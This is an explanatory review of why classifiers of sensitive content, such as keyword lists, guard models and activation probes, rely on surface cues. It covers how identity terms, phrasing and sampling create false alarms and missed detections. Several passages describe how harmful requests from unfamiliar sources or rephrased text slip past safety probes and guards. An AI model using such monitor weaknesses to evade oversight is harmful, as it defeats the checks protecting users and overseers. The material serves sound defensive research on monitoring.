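# Spurious and generalised features in classifiers of sensitive content

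## How these classifiers work and how a cue becomes predictive

A classifier of sensitive content is a program that decides whether a text belongs to a restricted category, such as hate speech, instructions for violence, private data or dangerous biology. Social platforms run these classifiers on users' comments, chatbot companies run them on requests and replies, and developers of language models run them on training data to remove material they don't want the model to learn from. Most of these classifiers are trained on texts that people or another model have labelled as harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier until its decisions match the labels.

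A classifier can match the labels on its examples without recognising harm. If the harmful examples happen to share a vocabulary, a way of phrasing requests or a habit of naming certain groups, the classifier can score well by detecting those instead. A surface cue is a feature of wording or form that a program can detect without understanding what the text says or asks for. Researchers disagree about how much real classifiers rely on surface cues. This matters in practice because a classifier that reacts to cues will block harmless texts that contain them and pass harmful texts that do not.

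### Four designs

The simplest design is a keyword list. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a list of 6,178 terms to remove weapons-relevant biology from a language model's training data. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 hazardous papers, then asked it whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazardous papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences. A document is flagged if it contains at least two listed terms. In their tests, the list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and 44% once they added general web pages to the test. These false positives are unsurprising, because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" that also appear in harmless documents. Hand-made lists also flag irrelevant documents. *Alignment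 Pretraining* (2026) describes one for finding texts about AI turning against people, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". Its makers aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled sample, and the list also flagged technical writing on software, ecology and military affairs.

The usual remedy for such false alarms is a fine-tuned text classifier. Developers make one by further training a small pretrained language model on labelled texts, so that it gives each new text a probability of belonging to the category. O'Brien and colleagues sent their suspect documents to such a classifier, based on ModernBERT and trained on 198,184 documents. The list alone removed 9.4% of documents from the data for the final stage of their language model's training, while the list and classifier together removed 5.0%. Detoxify, a widely known tool for scoring toxic comments, has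 the same basic design.

Guard models are larger classifiers, made by training a language model to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to Meta's Llama Guard in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. The operator gives the model the text and a list of forbidden categories, and the model outputs a verdict and the categories violated. Changing the policy can be as simple as changing the list. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 is Meta's general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B with further training for this task. Such models take seconds per request on an ordinary processor, so Cruz Filho and colleagues trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3, one of which takes about 24 milliseconds. These classifiers may also learn whatever cues Llama Guard 3 relied on.

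A probe does without a second language model. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on the internal activations of the model they want to monitor, meaning the numbers that model computes while it processes a text. The idea goes back, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, to Alain and Bengio's work on image-recognition networks. In its linear form:

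score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The operator then picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. Implementations differ in where h comes from. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the activations at the last token of the prompt in the model's last layer. The simplest probe tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) computes its score as an average over all tokens at a middle layer.

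Since the monitored model computes h anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made about as many errors as a Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites h as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of them are interpretable. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for "how to" questions in news headlines. Training a probe on these features lets an analyst see which ones contribute to a verdict, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did as well, even at exposing spurious correlations.

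### Role, procedure and vocabulary

The surface cues that matter for sensitive content fall roughly into three groups. A role cue names the profession, office or social group of whoever speaks, acts or is spoken of. "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" contains a role cue but is not insulting. People who attack a group usually name it, so group names often appear in texts labelled as toxic. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found this link for gender and race terms.

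A procedure cue is part of a text's form, such as "how to", numbered steps or the phrasing of an instruction. Wang and colleagues made harmless texts with these cues by replacing the dangerous object in a request with an innocent one, which gave prompts like "How to make a bread". Procedure cues can also predict that a text is harmless. On their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a harmful-request classifier trained on synthetic data. One SAE feature that weighed heavily towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers. Presumably the harmless half of the synthetic data contained many essay assignments.

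Predictive vocabulary consists of words that make a label more likely in the training data, whatever they mean in context. "How to kill a Python process" is a request about software, but a classifier may flag it because it contains "kill".

That last example also begins with "how to", so it carries two kinds of cue. The three groups used here are for ease of description. Wang and colleagues use the terms "instructional patterns" and "trigger words". Zhou and colleagues divide cues into occurrence, style and concept, which together contain seven types. One of those types, the difference between formal and casual language, does not fit well into any of the three groups used here.

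### One word in two settings

Suppose the training data for a biology filter consist of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and the word "pathogen" occurs in 600 of the harmful texts and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 610 texts that contain the word, 98% are harmful, compared with 50% of the whole collection. Any method that learns from these data will give the word a large weight, which is justified for these data.

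Now suppose a biology laboratory installs the filter and its staff send 10,000 messages, ten of which are harmful. "Pathogen" is an everyday word there, so it occurs in 4,000 of the harmless messages as well as 6 of the harmful ones. Of the 4,006 messages that contain it, 0.15% are harmful, compared with 0.10% of all messages, so the word has little predictive value in the laboratory even though its meaning is the same.

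Two changes cause that fall. The first is that harm is much rarer in the laboratory than in the training data, which lowers the figure for any imperfect detector, including one that tracks real harm. If the staff used "pathogen" as rarely as the writers of the harmless training texts did, in 1% of harmless messages, the word would appear in about 100 of them, and 6 of the 106 messages containing it, or 5.7%, would be harmful. Rarity alone therefore takes the figure from 98% to below 6%. The rest of the drop, to 0.15%, occurs because the staff use the word much more often in harmless messages, and only this part is a failure of the cue.

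The standard error measures separate the two. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither depends on how common harm is. The same holds for AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a crude classifier that flags every text containing "pathogen", the numbers are these:

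| | Training data | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts with the word | 600 of 1,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmless texts with the word | 10 of 1,000 | 4,000 of 9,990 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Harmful share of texts with the word | 98% | 0.15% |

Recall is unchanged, so testing the filter only on harmful texts, as is common, would not reveal the problem. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that all five of their public test benchmarks contained only unsafe prompts, so they set aside 600 harmless ones, many of which look like violations. Their smallest generative imitator wrongly flagged 3.8% of these, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. The difference is about six prompts, too few to support a strong conclusion.

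AUC is also limited because it measures how well a classifier ranks examples, while an operator has to choose a threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, therefore also report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate would mean about 100 false alarms in the invented laboratory, for at most ten real cases. A probe that ranks well can still raise many false alarms. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, and they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a different set, OR-Bench, the same kind of probe flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

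### Shortcuts

Researchers knew about the general problem long before chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave it the name still used today, shortcut learning. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as real-world use. Most of its examples involve images. A network that recognises cows on grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Another, trained to find pneumonia in X-rays, had learned to identify the hospital, which predicted the diagnosis because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

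Their toy experiment shows why such failures stay hidden. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, size (the moons were smaller) or location all give the right answers on the original layout, so testing on randomly held-out pictures can't distinguish them. That requires data that differ systematically from the training data, which is why researchers use leave-one-dataset-out testing, where they train on all datasets but one and test on the one left out.

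The same happens with text classifiers. Zhou and colleagues added the word "honestly" to short texts labelled by emotion. The word appeared in none of the neutral texts, all of the excited ones, and an intermediate share of those labelled amusement or joy. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to classify the texts with 91% accuracy. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test texts, accuracy dropped to 20%. This is a worst case, because cues in real data are usually weaker and compete with better evidence.

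Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish world-induced correlations, which exist outside the dataset, from sampling-induced ones, which arise from how the data was collected. The correlation between group names and attacks is world-induced, because attackers name the group they attack. If a developer takes all the harmful prompts from a benchmark of terse commands and all the harmless ones from a collection of rambling questions, the dataset will have a sampling-induced correlation between terseness and harm. Adding more data of the same kind removes neither correlation. Training doesn't direct the classifier towards the right feature either, because it rewards correct labels however the classifier arrives at them. As Steinmann and colleagues explain, training tends to favour a cue that is easier to learn or less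 noisy than the evidence the developers had in mind.

### Correlation, readability and dependence

Arguments about shortcuts often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One concerns only the data, where the cue correlates with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write this as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), where Y is the label and A an attribute of the text. Learning that the attribute has the value a changes the probability of the label. Anyone can check this by counting, as with the 98% and the 50% above. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation by this inequality. That definition is too broad on its own, because the inequality also holds for features that really do mark harm. A correlation is spurious when it fails in the settings where the classifier has to work, and it is a shortcut if a trained classifier relies on it anyway. A generalised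 feature is one that still predicts the label when source, topic or wording changes.

A different claim is that the cue can be read from the language model's activations. This can be tested by training a second probe to predict from h whether the text contains "pathogen". The probe will almost certainly succeed, because language models represent a great deal about their input. Peng and colleagues note that even a word's part of speech can be recovered from the activations with one linear transformation. We would therefore learn little about the harm probe from the second probe's success. The same caution applies to the harm probe's own label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that probes for true statements failed on simple negations, which led critics to suspect that the probes had found something that merely correlated with truth in the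 training data. How well a label can be read from the activations also depends on the surrounding text. David and Fomin appended an instruction to classify the message, and on two of their three models this clearly improved detection on unfamiliar datasets, even when the classes had the meaningless names A and B.

A further claim, and the one most people have in mind, is that the verdict depends on the cue. Suppose an editor removes "pathogen" from a text without changing anything else of substance, and the activation vector moves by δ. The sum inside a linear probe's sigmoid then changes by w·δ. If w·δ is zero, the word has no influence on the verdict, even if a second probe could easily detect it. If w·δ is −2, the odds of harm fall by a factor of about 7.4, and a score of 0.90 drops to 0.55. Tests of reliance remove the cue and look for such a shift. Minimal pairs instead use two texts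 that differ as little as possible but have different correct labels. They show whether the verdict follows the meaning.

A cue can predict a label in the training data without the model relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" was present. Yet of two similar models trained on this data, BERT relied on the cues for contradiction and RoBERTa did not, a difference that counting words in the dataset could not have revealed. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that charts a feature's activity against a classifier's predicted probabilities. Such charts are a good way to find features the classifier might be relying on, but they can't confirm that it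 does.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about classifiers of sensitive content. Wang and colleagues hold that probes mostly learn surface features of their training data, the phrasings and trigger words that distinguish one dataset from another. A more hopeful view is that models do learn the category, and that classifiers fail where their training examples lacked variety. The gains Kramár and colleagues got from diverse training data give this view some support. Others conclude that the same cue can be spurious in one classifier and legitimate evidence in another, because the task determines which features are relevant, as Steinmann and colleagues say of shortcuts in general.

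## The view that classifiers mostly learn the surface of their training data

The case for this view starts with how people collect texts. A dataset needs thousands of harmful examples, but harmful texts are rare in most places. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones. Researchers therefore look for abuse where they expect to find it, which creates patterns in the data that a classifier can use.

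### How collection creates cues

Researchers often find abuse by searching for posts with keywords that tend to appear near it, then asking people to label those posts. The keywords largely determine the dataset's topics. If the search returns many sexist posts about football and few non-sexist ones, the word "football" becomes a predictor of sexism in the dataset.

A similar problem arises when most of the abusive posts come from a few accounts, because a classifier can do well by recognising how those people write or what they write about. Datasets of chatbot prompts often have the correlations from sampling described earlier, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different published collections.

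Researchers usually look for the resulting cue words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) ]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. With base-2 logarithms, each additional point means the word and label occur together twice as often relative to chance. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found the word "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their data and 0.5% of all comments. That is six times the rate expected by chance, or a PMI of about 2.6.

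### Identity terms and role words

Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a Google group that built tools for moderating online comments. They trained their classifier, a neural network, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In Jigsaw slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser, a naively trained model scores "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46.

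The word counts explain much of this. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (six times 9.6%), so a classifier given only that word would be right more often than not if it labelled the comment toxic. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a five-word sentence like "I am a gay man" had two features associated with toxicity.

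To test the explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. Nearly all the passages were harmless, and they contained the most affected identity terms. The team added enough of them to bring the toxic share for each term, at each range of comment length, into line with the dataset as a whole. They then retrained the network and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which put many identity terms into the same templates. They measured bias by adding up, over all the terms, the gap between the false-positive rate for that term and the overall rate. This total fell by 29% after the change, but rose by 5% when they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

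This experiment is better evidence than the word counts because it shows that changing the composition of the data changes the errors. The problem is also easy to miss, since the original network had an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary held-out comments and the rebalanced one had 0.959. A developer who ran only this usual test would have had no reason to prefer the rebalanced network.

Wiegand and colleagues showed that the problem goes well beyond identity terms. They compared six datasets of abusive language and noticed an oddity in the one that researchers used most, a collection of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The rest expressed abuse through stereotypes, sarcasm and the like, which should make them hard to detect. Yet a simple text classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 on this dataset,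 against 71.8 on another where 51% of the abusive posts contained such a word. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful; here it is averaged over the two classes, and 100 is perfect.)

The words that predicted abuse explained this. In a dataset collected by something closer to random sampling, the words with the highest PMI with abuse were nearly all insults and obscenities. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top ten included "football", "sport" and four words for roles: "commentator", "comedian", "announcer" and "driver". The collection contained many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, many of them sexist, but very few ordinary tweets about commentators.

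Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were, so it flagged at least 68% of the harmless tweets. In a separate test, they deleted 25 topic words from the original data and retrained the classifier, which lowered its F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7. Not all of the remaining score reflects real detection of abuse, because they left other biased words in the dataset.

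Authorship was just as lopsided. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. Two other research groups had improved their scores on this dataset by giving their classifiers information about the author. Such information is unlikely to help on a real platform, where racist posts come from many people.

When Wiegand and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 53.0 and 61.7. Its lower scores on other datasets may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as abuse, because the datasets had different annotation rules. But classifiers transferred well between the two largest datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of tweets, which were sampled almost at random. The classifier trained on the comments scored 85.8 on the tweets, and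 the one trained on the tweets scored 84.7 on the comments, each only a few points below its score on its own dataset. Most of the abusive posts in these two datasets contained openly abusive words, which are also vocabulary but remain predictive in other datasets.

### Cues that remain after careful sampling

Later researchers tried to avoid these mistakes, with mixed results. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, chose four hate-speech datasets whose makers had avoided keyword searches. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Words with no hateful meaning still ranked among the best predictors. "People", "Trump" and "RT", the old label for a retweet, were in the top ten for Twitter, and "women" was in the top ten for Reddit and Gab.

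Ramponi and Tonelli use the term "lexical artefacts" for words that strongly predict the label, and divide them into authentic and spurious ones. Authentic artefacts are words that often express hate or accompany it, such as slurs, "stupid" and "kill". Spurious artefacts are words that should not predict hate, whether they name a group ("muslims", "women") or not ("people", "country"). Two annotators with experience in this area sorted the 200 most predictive tokens (words or parts of words) and did not fully agree on which ones a classifier should ignore. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion.

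They then replaced every spurious identity term in the training posts with one placeholder token, so that the classifier could not connect particular groups with hate. A BERT classifier trained on Twitter had wrongly flagged 40% of harmless Stormfront posts that contained such terms; after the change, it flagged 12%. The false-positive rate on posts with identity terms fell in all sixteen combinations of training and test platform. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had relied on the names of groups.

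Another result of the same experiment fits the view less well. Overall F1 fell in fourteen of the sixteen combinations, usually by one to five points, on unfamiliar platforms as well as familiar ones. Group names therefore carried some information about hate even on platforms the classifier had never seen. Such a cue causes unfair errors, but unlike "commentator", it isn't an accident of one dataset.

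In *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023) found a similar division in nine hate-speech datasets. Identity words predicted hate in almost all of them, while sentence patterns such as "Trump is" or "The wall should" mostly predicted it within a single dataset. Both patterns are neutral, but they had appeared in heated arguments about American politics. Counting single words would miss such patterns, so Zhang and colleagues used a program that infers a grammar from the training texts, then measured which parts of that grammar correlated with hate.

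To decide which patterns were spurious, they defined a score called relative spuriousness:

RS = D_local − D_global

D_local and D_global both measure how much the predicted probability of "hateful" drops when a pattern is removed from hateful texts that contain it. D_local is the drop for a classifier trained on one dataset, and D_global is the average drop across classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. A pattern gets a high score if removing it affects the first classifier but has little effect on average across the nine.

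This definition is sensible for "Trump is", but it fails for a cue that all the datasets share. If all nine classifiers react to the word "Jew", the two terms cancel out and the word is not counted as spurious. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by treating identity words separately. Tests on unfamiliar datasets have the same weakness in general, since a classifier can pass them by using a cue that those datasets share with its training data.

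### Refusals and gene sequences

The problem also appears in newer classifiers, such as guard models that judge chatbots' replies. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels in two datasets used to train these models. In WildGuardMix, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts is labelled "harmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are. Guards trained on these datasets gave the wording of refusals too much weight when judging whether a reply was harmful. Developers could have seen this risk by counting the labels before training.

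In *VESTIGE*, Chakravertty and Maheshwari (2026) used a DNA language model to repair damaged mammoth genes. To check that its output did not resemble genes that help bacteria cause disease, they trained a small neural network on 266 stretches of bacterial virulence genes and 626 harmless stretches, each 300 bases long. On held-out data, the network had an AUC of 0.935 and a recall of 75.5%.

The network flagged 11 of the 626 reconstructed stretches, or 1.8%. The same eleven flags appeared in the corresponding genes of the modern Asian elephant, so the repair had not introduced anything dangerous. Six were in a gene whose protein contains a repeated motif also found in bacterial proteins. Three were in a gene with an unusually high proportion of the bases G and C, which made its overall composition resemble that of bacterial DNA. Chakravertty and Maheshwari attribute the false alarms to these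 two features.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and it does not account for two of the eleven flags. A simple test would be to shuffle the bases of the flagged stretches, which would keep the composition but destroy the gene. If the network still flagged the shuffled sequences, it would be reacting to composition. Because there were so few training examples, the case shows only that a sequence classifier may have the same weakness as a text classifier.

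### Three studies of probes

A bag-of-words classifier uses only the words in a text, whereas a probe uses the activations of a large language model that has already processed the whole text. Wang and colleagues argue that this difference does little to keep probes from learning the surface of their training data. Their paper, the fullest statement of the view for language models, consists of an opening test followed by three studies.

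They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their main probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 texts from each. The harmless texts came from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions and questions. Accuracy was above 98% on test texts from the same two datasets.

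In the first test, probes were trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench requests and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench requests. Larger models did no better. The choice of training data mattered more, since probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions never recognised more than 7.5% of the HarmBench requests.

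These two test sets contain only harmful requests, so the figures are recall, and a probe that classified everything as harmless would score zero. The results on Dolly count against the explanation that the probes ranked harmful texts above harmless ones and merely had a badly placed threshold. A probe that did so reliably would flag a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones at any threshold. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training data, however, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For example, the probe on the largest Llama model, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench.

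Sentence form may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on its own data and miss most of the new harmful requests. It would also flag some of the many harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their later studies find that sentence form matters.

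The first of the three studies replaced the probe with naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods of text classification. It counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class, and then adds up the evidence:

log [P(harmful | text) / P(harmless | text)] = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | harmful) / P(wᵢ | harmless)]

Each wᵢ is a word or word sequence in the text. The method treats these as independent and does not represent the request being made. It still reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same pairs of datasets, mostly above 0.95. An accuracy of 98% on such data is therefore not evidence that a probe has learned the concept of harm.

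The second study tested the probes on the "How to make a bread" prompts mentioned earlier, which OpenAI's GPT-4o produced by altering the harmful originals. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 8% to 37% on these prompts. Their table's caption says that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the altered prompts, but their later discussion makes clear that accuracy here means the share a probe correctly called harmless. The probes therefore still flagged between 63% and 92% of prompts that no longer asked for anything harmful.

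In the third study, GPT-4o rephrased the altered prompts, changing their sentence structure but keeping their harmless content. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Because the content was the same, the change in classification must have come from the form. To test the effect of vocabulary, Wang and colleagues also ran probes on the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

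Expressed as the share of texts that the probes flagged, the results are easier to compare:

| Test texts | Correct verdict | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4–43.4% |
| Dolly | harmless | 4.8–20.8% |
| Harmful prompts with innocent content | harmless | 63–92% |
| The same, rephrased | harmless | 0–17% |
| Safe prompts in XSTest | harmless | 40–80% |

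Wang and colleagues tested whether their choice of probe explained the poor results. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the altered prompts as the support vector machine, classifying 23% to 30% of them as harmless. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on AdvBench. The first-layer probe reached 94% to 98% on its own datasets, although the language model has barely begun to process the text at that layer. Safety training made no clear difference. In two of the three model families, the probe did slightly better on AdvBench with the version that had no safety training.

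### How much follows from the studies

The experiments show convincingly that these probes relied on surface cues. Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing. The main problem with that claim is the training data. When every harmful text comes from one dataset and every harmless text from another, any feature that identifies a text's source also predicts its label perfectly.

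The small training sets make the probes more likely to learn surface features. Each probe had at most 800 training texts, because a fifth of the data went into the test set. Activation vectors usually have more dimensions than that, and when dimensions outnumber examples, there are almost always infinitely many linear boundaries that separate the two classes perfectly. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, which tends to reflect whatever differs most between the two collections. That could be harm, but it could just as well be the length of the texts or whether they are questions.

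Testing other types of probe doesn't remove this difficulty. Logistic regression and the small neural network learned from the same kind of paired datasets, so their failure could equally be due to the data or to probing. Separating the two explanations would require training the same probes on harmful and harmless texts from many sources, ideally including some that supply both.

The good results of naive Bayes also support a weaker conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. They show that surface cues were enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes used those cues. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every text and still use different features, as in the example of the stars and moons. The evidence that the probes used surface cues comes from the second and third studies, which changed the texts and checked how the probes classified them.

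Those two studies also have weaknesses. The instructions asked GPT-4o to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, such as "bomb" with "book". Another example turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes", but "lauder" isn't an English word. A language model given such a prompt may treat the odd word as a misspelling and still represent the original meaning, in which case the probe would be reacting partly to harm. This probably affects only some of the prompts, but the paper does not report how many were nonsensical.

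Wang and colleagues report results for rephrased harmless prompts but not for harmful prompts rephrased in the same way, which would have made the rephrasing study much more informative. The opening test suggests that these probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless, whatever the request. If so, rephrasing may have worked because it made the prompts look less like the harmful training set. The probes would still be relying on surface form, but the results of 83% to 100% would reflect a general tendency to output "harmless" rather than a recovered ability to recognise harmless content.

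Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most, and found that harmful prompts lay close to their altered versions. They took this to suggest that the models mainly represent structure. But such a plot shows only about two of thousands of directions, and a probe can use any of the others.

The last experiment in the paper counts against this view. Wang and colleagues asked three of the same language models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. The models had not been trained for this task on these pairs of datasets, so they can't have picked up the accidental differences that misled the probes. Wang and colleagues accept that the models understand harm when asked, and they blame the probes for the failures.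 However, they did not ask the models about the altered prompts, so it is unknown whether the models would have passed the test that the probes failed.

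## The view that models learn the category and fail for want of varied data

The language models in Wang and colleagues' last experiment recognised harmful requests when asked, so they must compute the difference between harmful and harmless somewhere. The more hopeful view is that the probes missed this difference because other features separated the two training collections just as well. If developers train a probe on data in which only harm separates the classes, it should detect harm.

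### How varied data remove a cue

Two hypothetical collections each contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. In the narrow collection, all requests with the same label come from a single source. The varied collection draws harmful and harmless requests from many sources, so each cue is equally common in both. The last row of the table represents a pattern in the language model's activations that responds to harm, with some errors.

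| Feature | Narrow: harmful | Narrow: harmless | Varied: harmful | Varied: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a nurse (role) | 700 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Begins with "how to" (phrasing) | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Concerns medicines (topic) | 800 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Harm pattern in the activations | 900 | 50 | 900 | 50 |

In the narrow collection, a rule that flags every request beginning with "how to" is right 90% of the time, and a rule based on the harm pattern is right 92.5% of the time. If the three cues occur independently within each class, a rule that flags any request with at least two of them is right 92.8% of the time, so a classifier can do slightly better on these data by ignoring harm. In the varied collection, a rule based on any single cue is right half the time, no better than chance.

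The same thing shows up in the arithmetic of training. For a linear classifier with the sigmoid described earlier, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weight of a cue c is

∂L/∂w_c = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the texts that contain the cue, pᵢ is the predicted probability of harm, and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. Before training, every pᵢ is 0.5. In the narrow collection, the slope for "how to" is 900 × (−0.5) + 100 × 0.5 = −400, so training raises that weight quickly. In the varied collection it is zero. The slope for the harm pattern is −425 in both. Training usually works through the data in small batches, and a batch with many harmful "how to" requests may push the weight up for a while, but later batches push it back.

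The argument assumes that the activations already contain a harm pattern. If they didn't, a classifier trained on varied data would have nothing to learn and would perform at chance on new texts. Good results on data from new sources therefore support both halves of the view, provided those sources don't share the old cues.

### High stakes in medicine, law and finance

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* with this problem in mind. They wanted a probe that detects conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Conversations that could lead to a wrong dose, a missed court deadline or a ruinous investment all belong to this category, but they have little vocabulary in common.

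When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and the same kind of people. The pairs covered more than 40 topics, including law, finance, medicine and pets. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, matching the two in tone, language, length and style. In one pair, both messages are anxious pleas about the environment, one about a chemical plant illegally discharging waste and the other about pupils losing interest in a composting project. The finished dataset had about 8,000 messages in four languages.

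The researchers trained several probes on a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B and chose one that learns which tokens to give more weight. Its AUC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included doctors' reports, social media posts and records of chatbots using software tools. A classifier based on word counts did much worse on the outside data. Within the synthetic data, training on one tone, language, length or style and testing on another did not significantly change the probe's accuracy.

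This is a much better result than Wang and colleagues got from their probes on unfamiliar datasets, although the measures differ and it is easier to score well on AUC. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model that McKenzie and colleagues compared it with caught 55%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%, which suggests that those criteria are at least reasonable.

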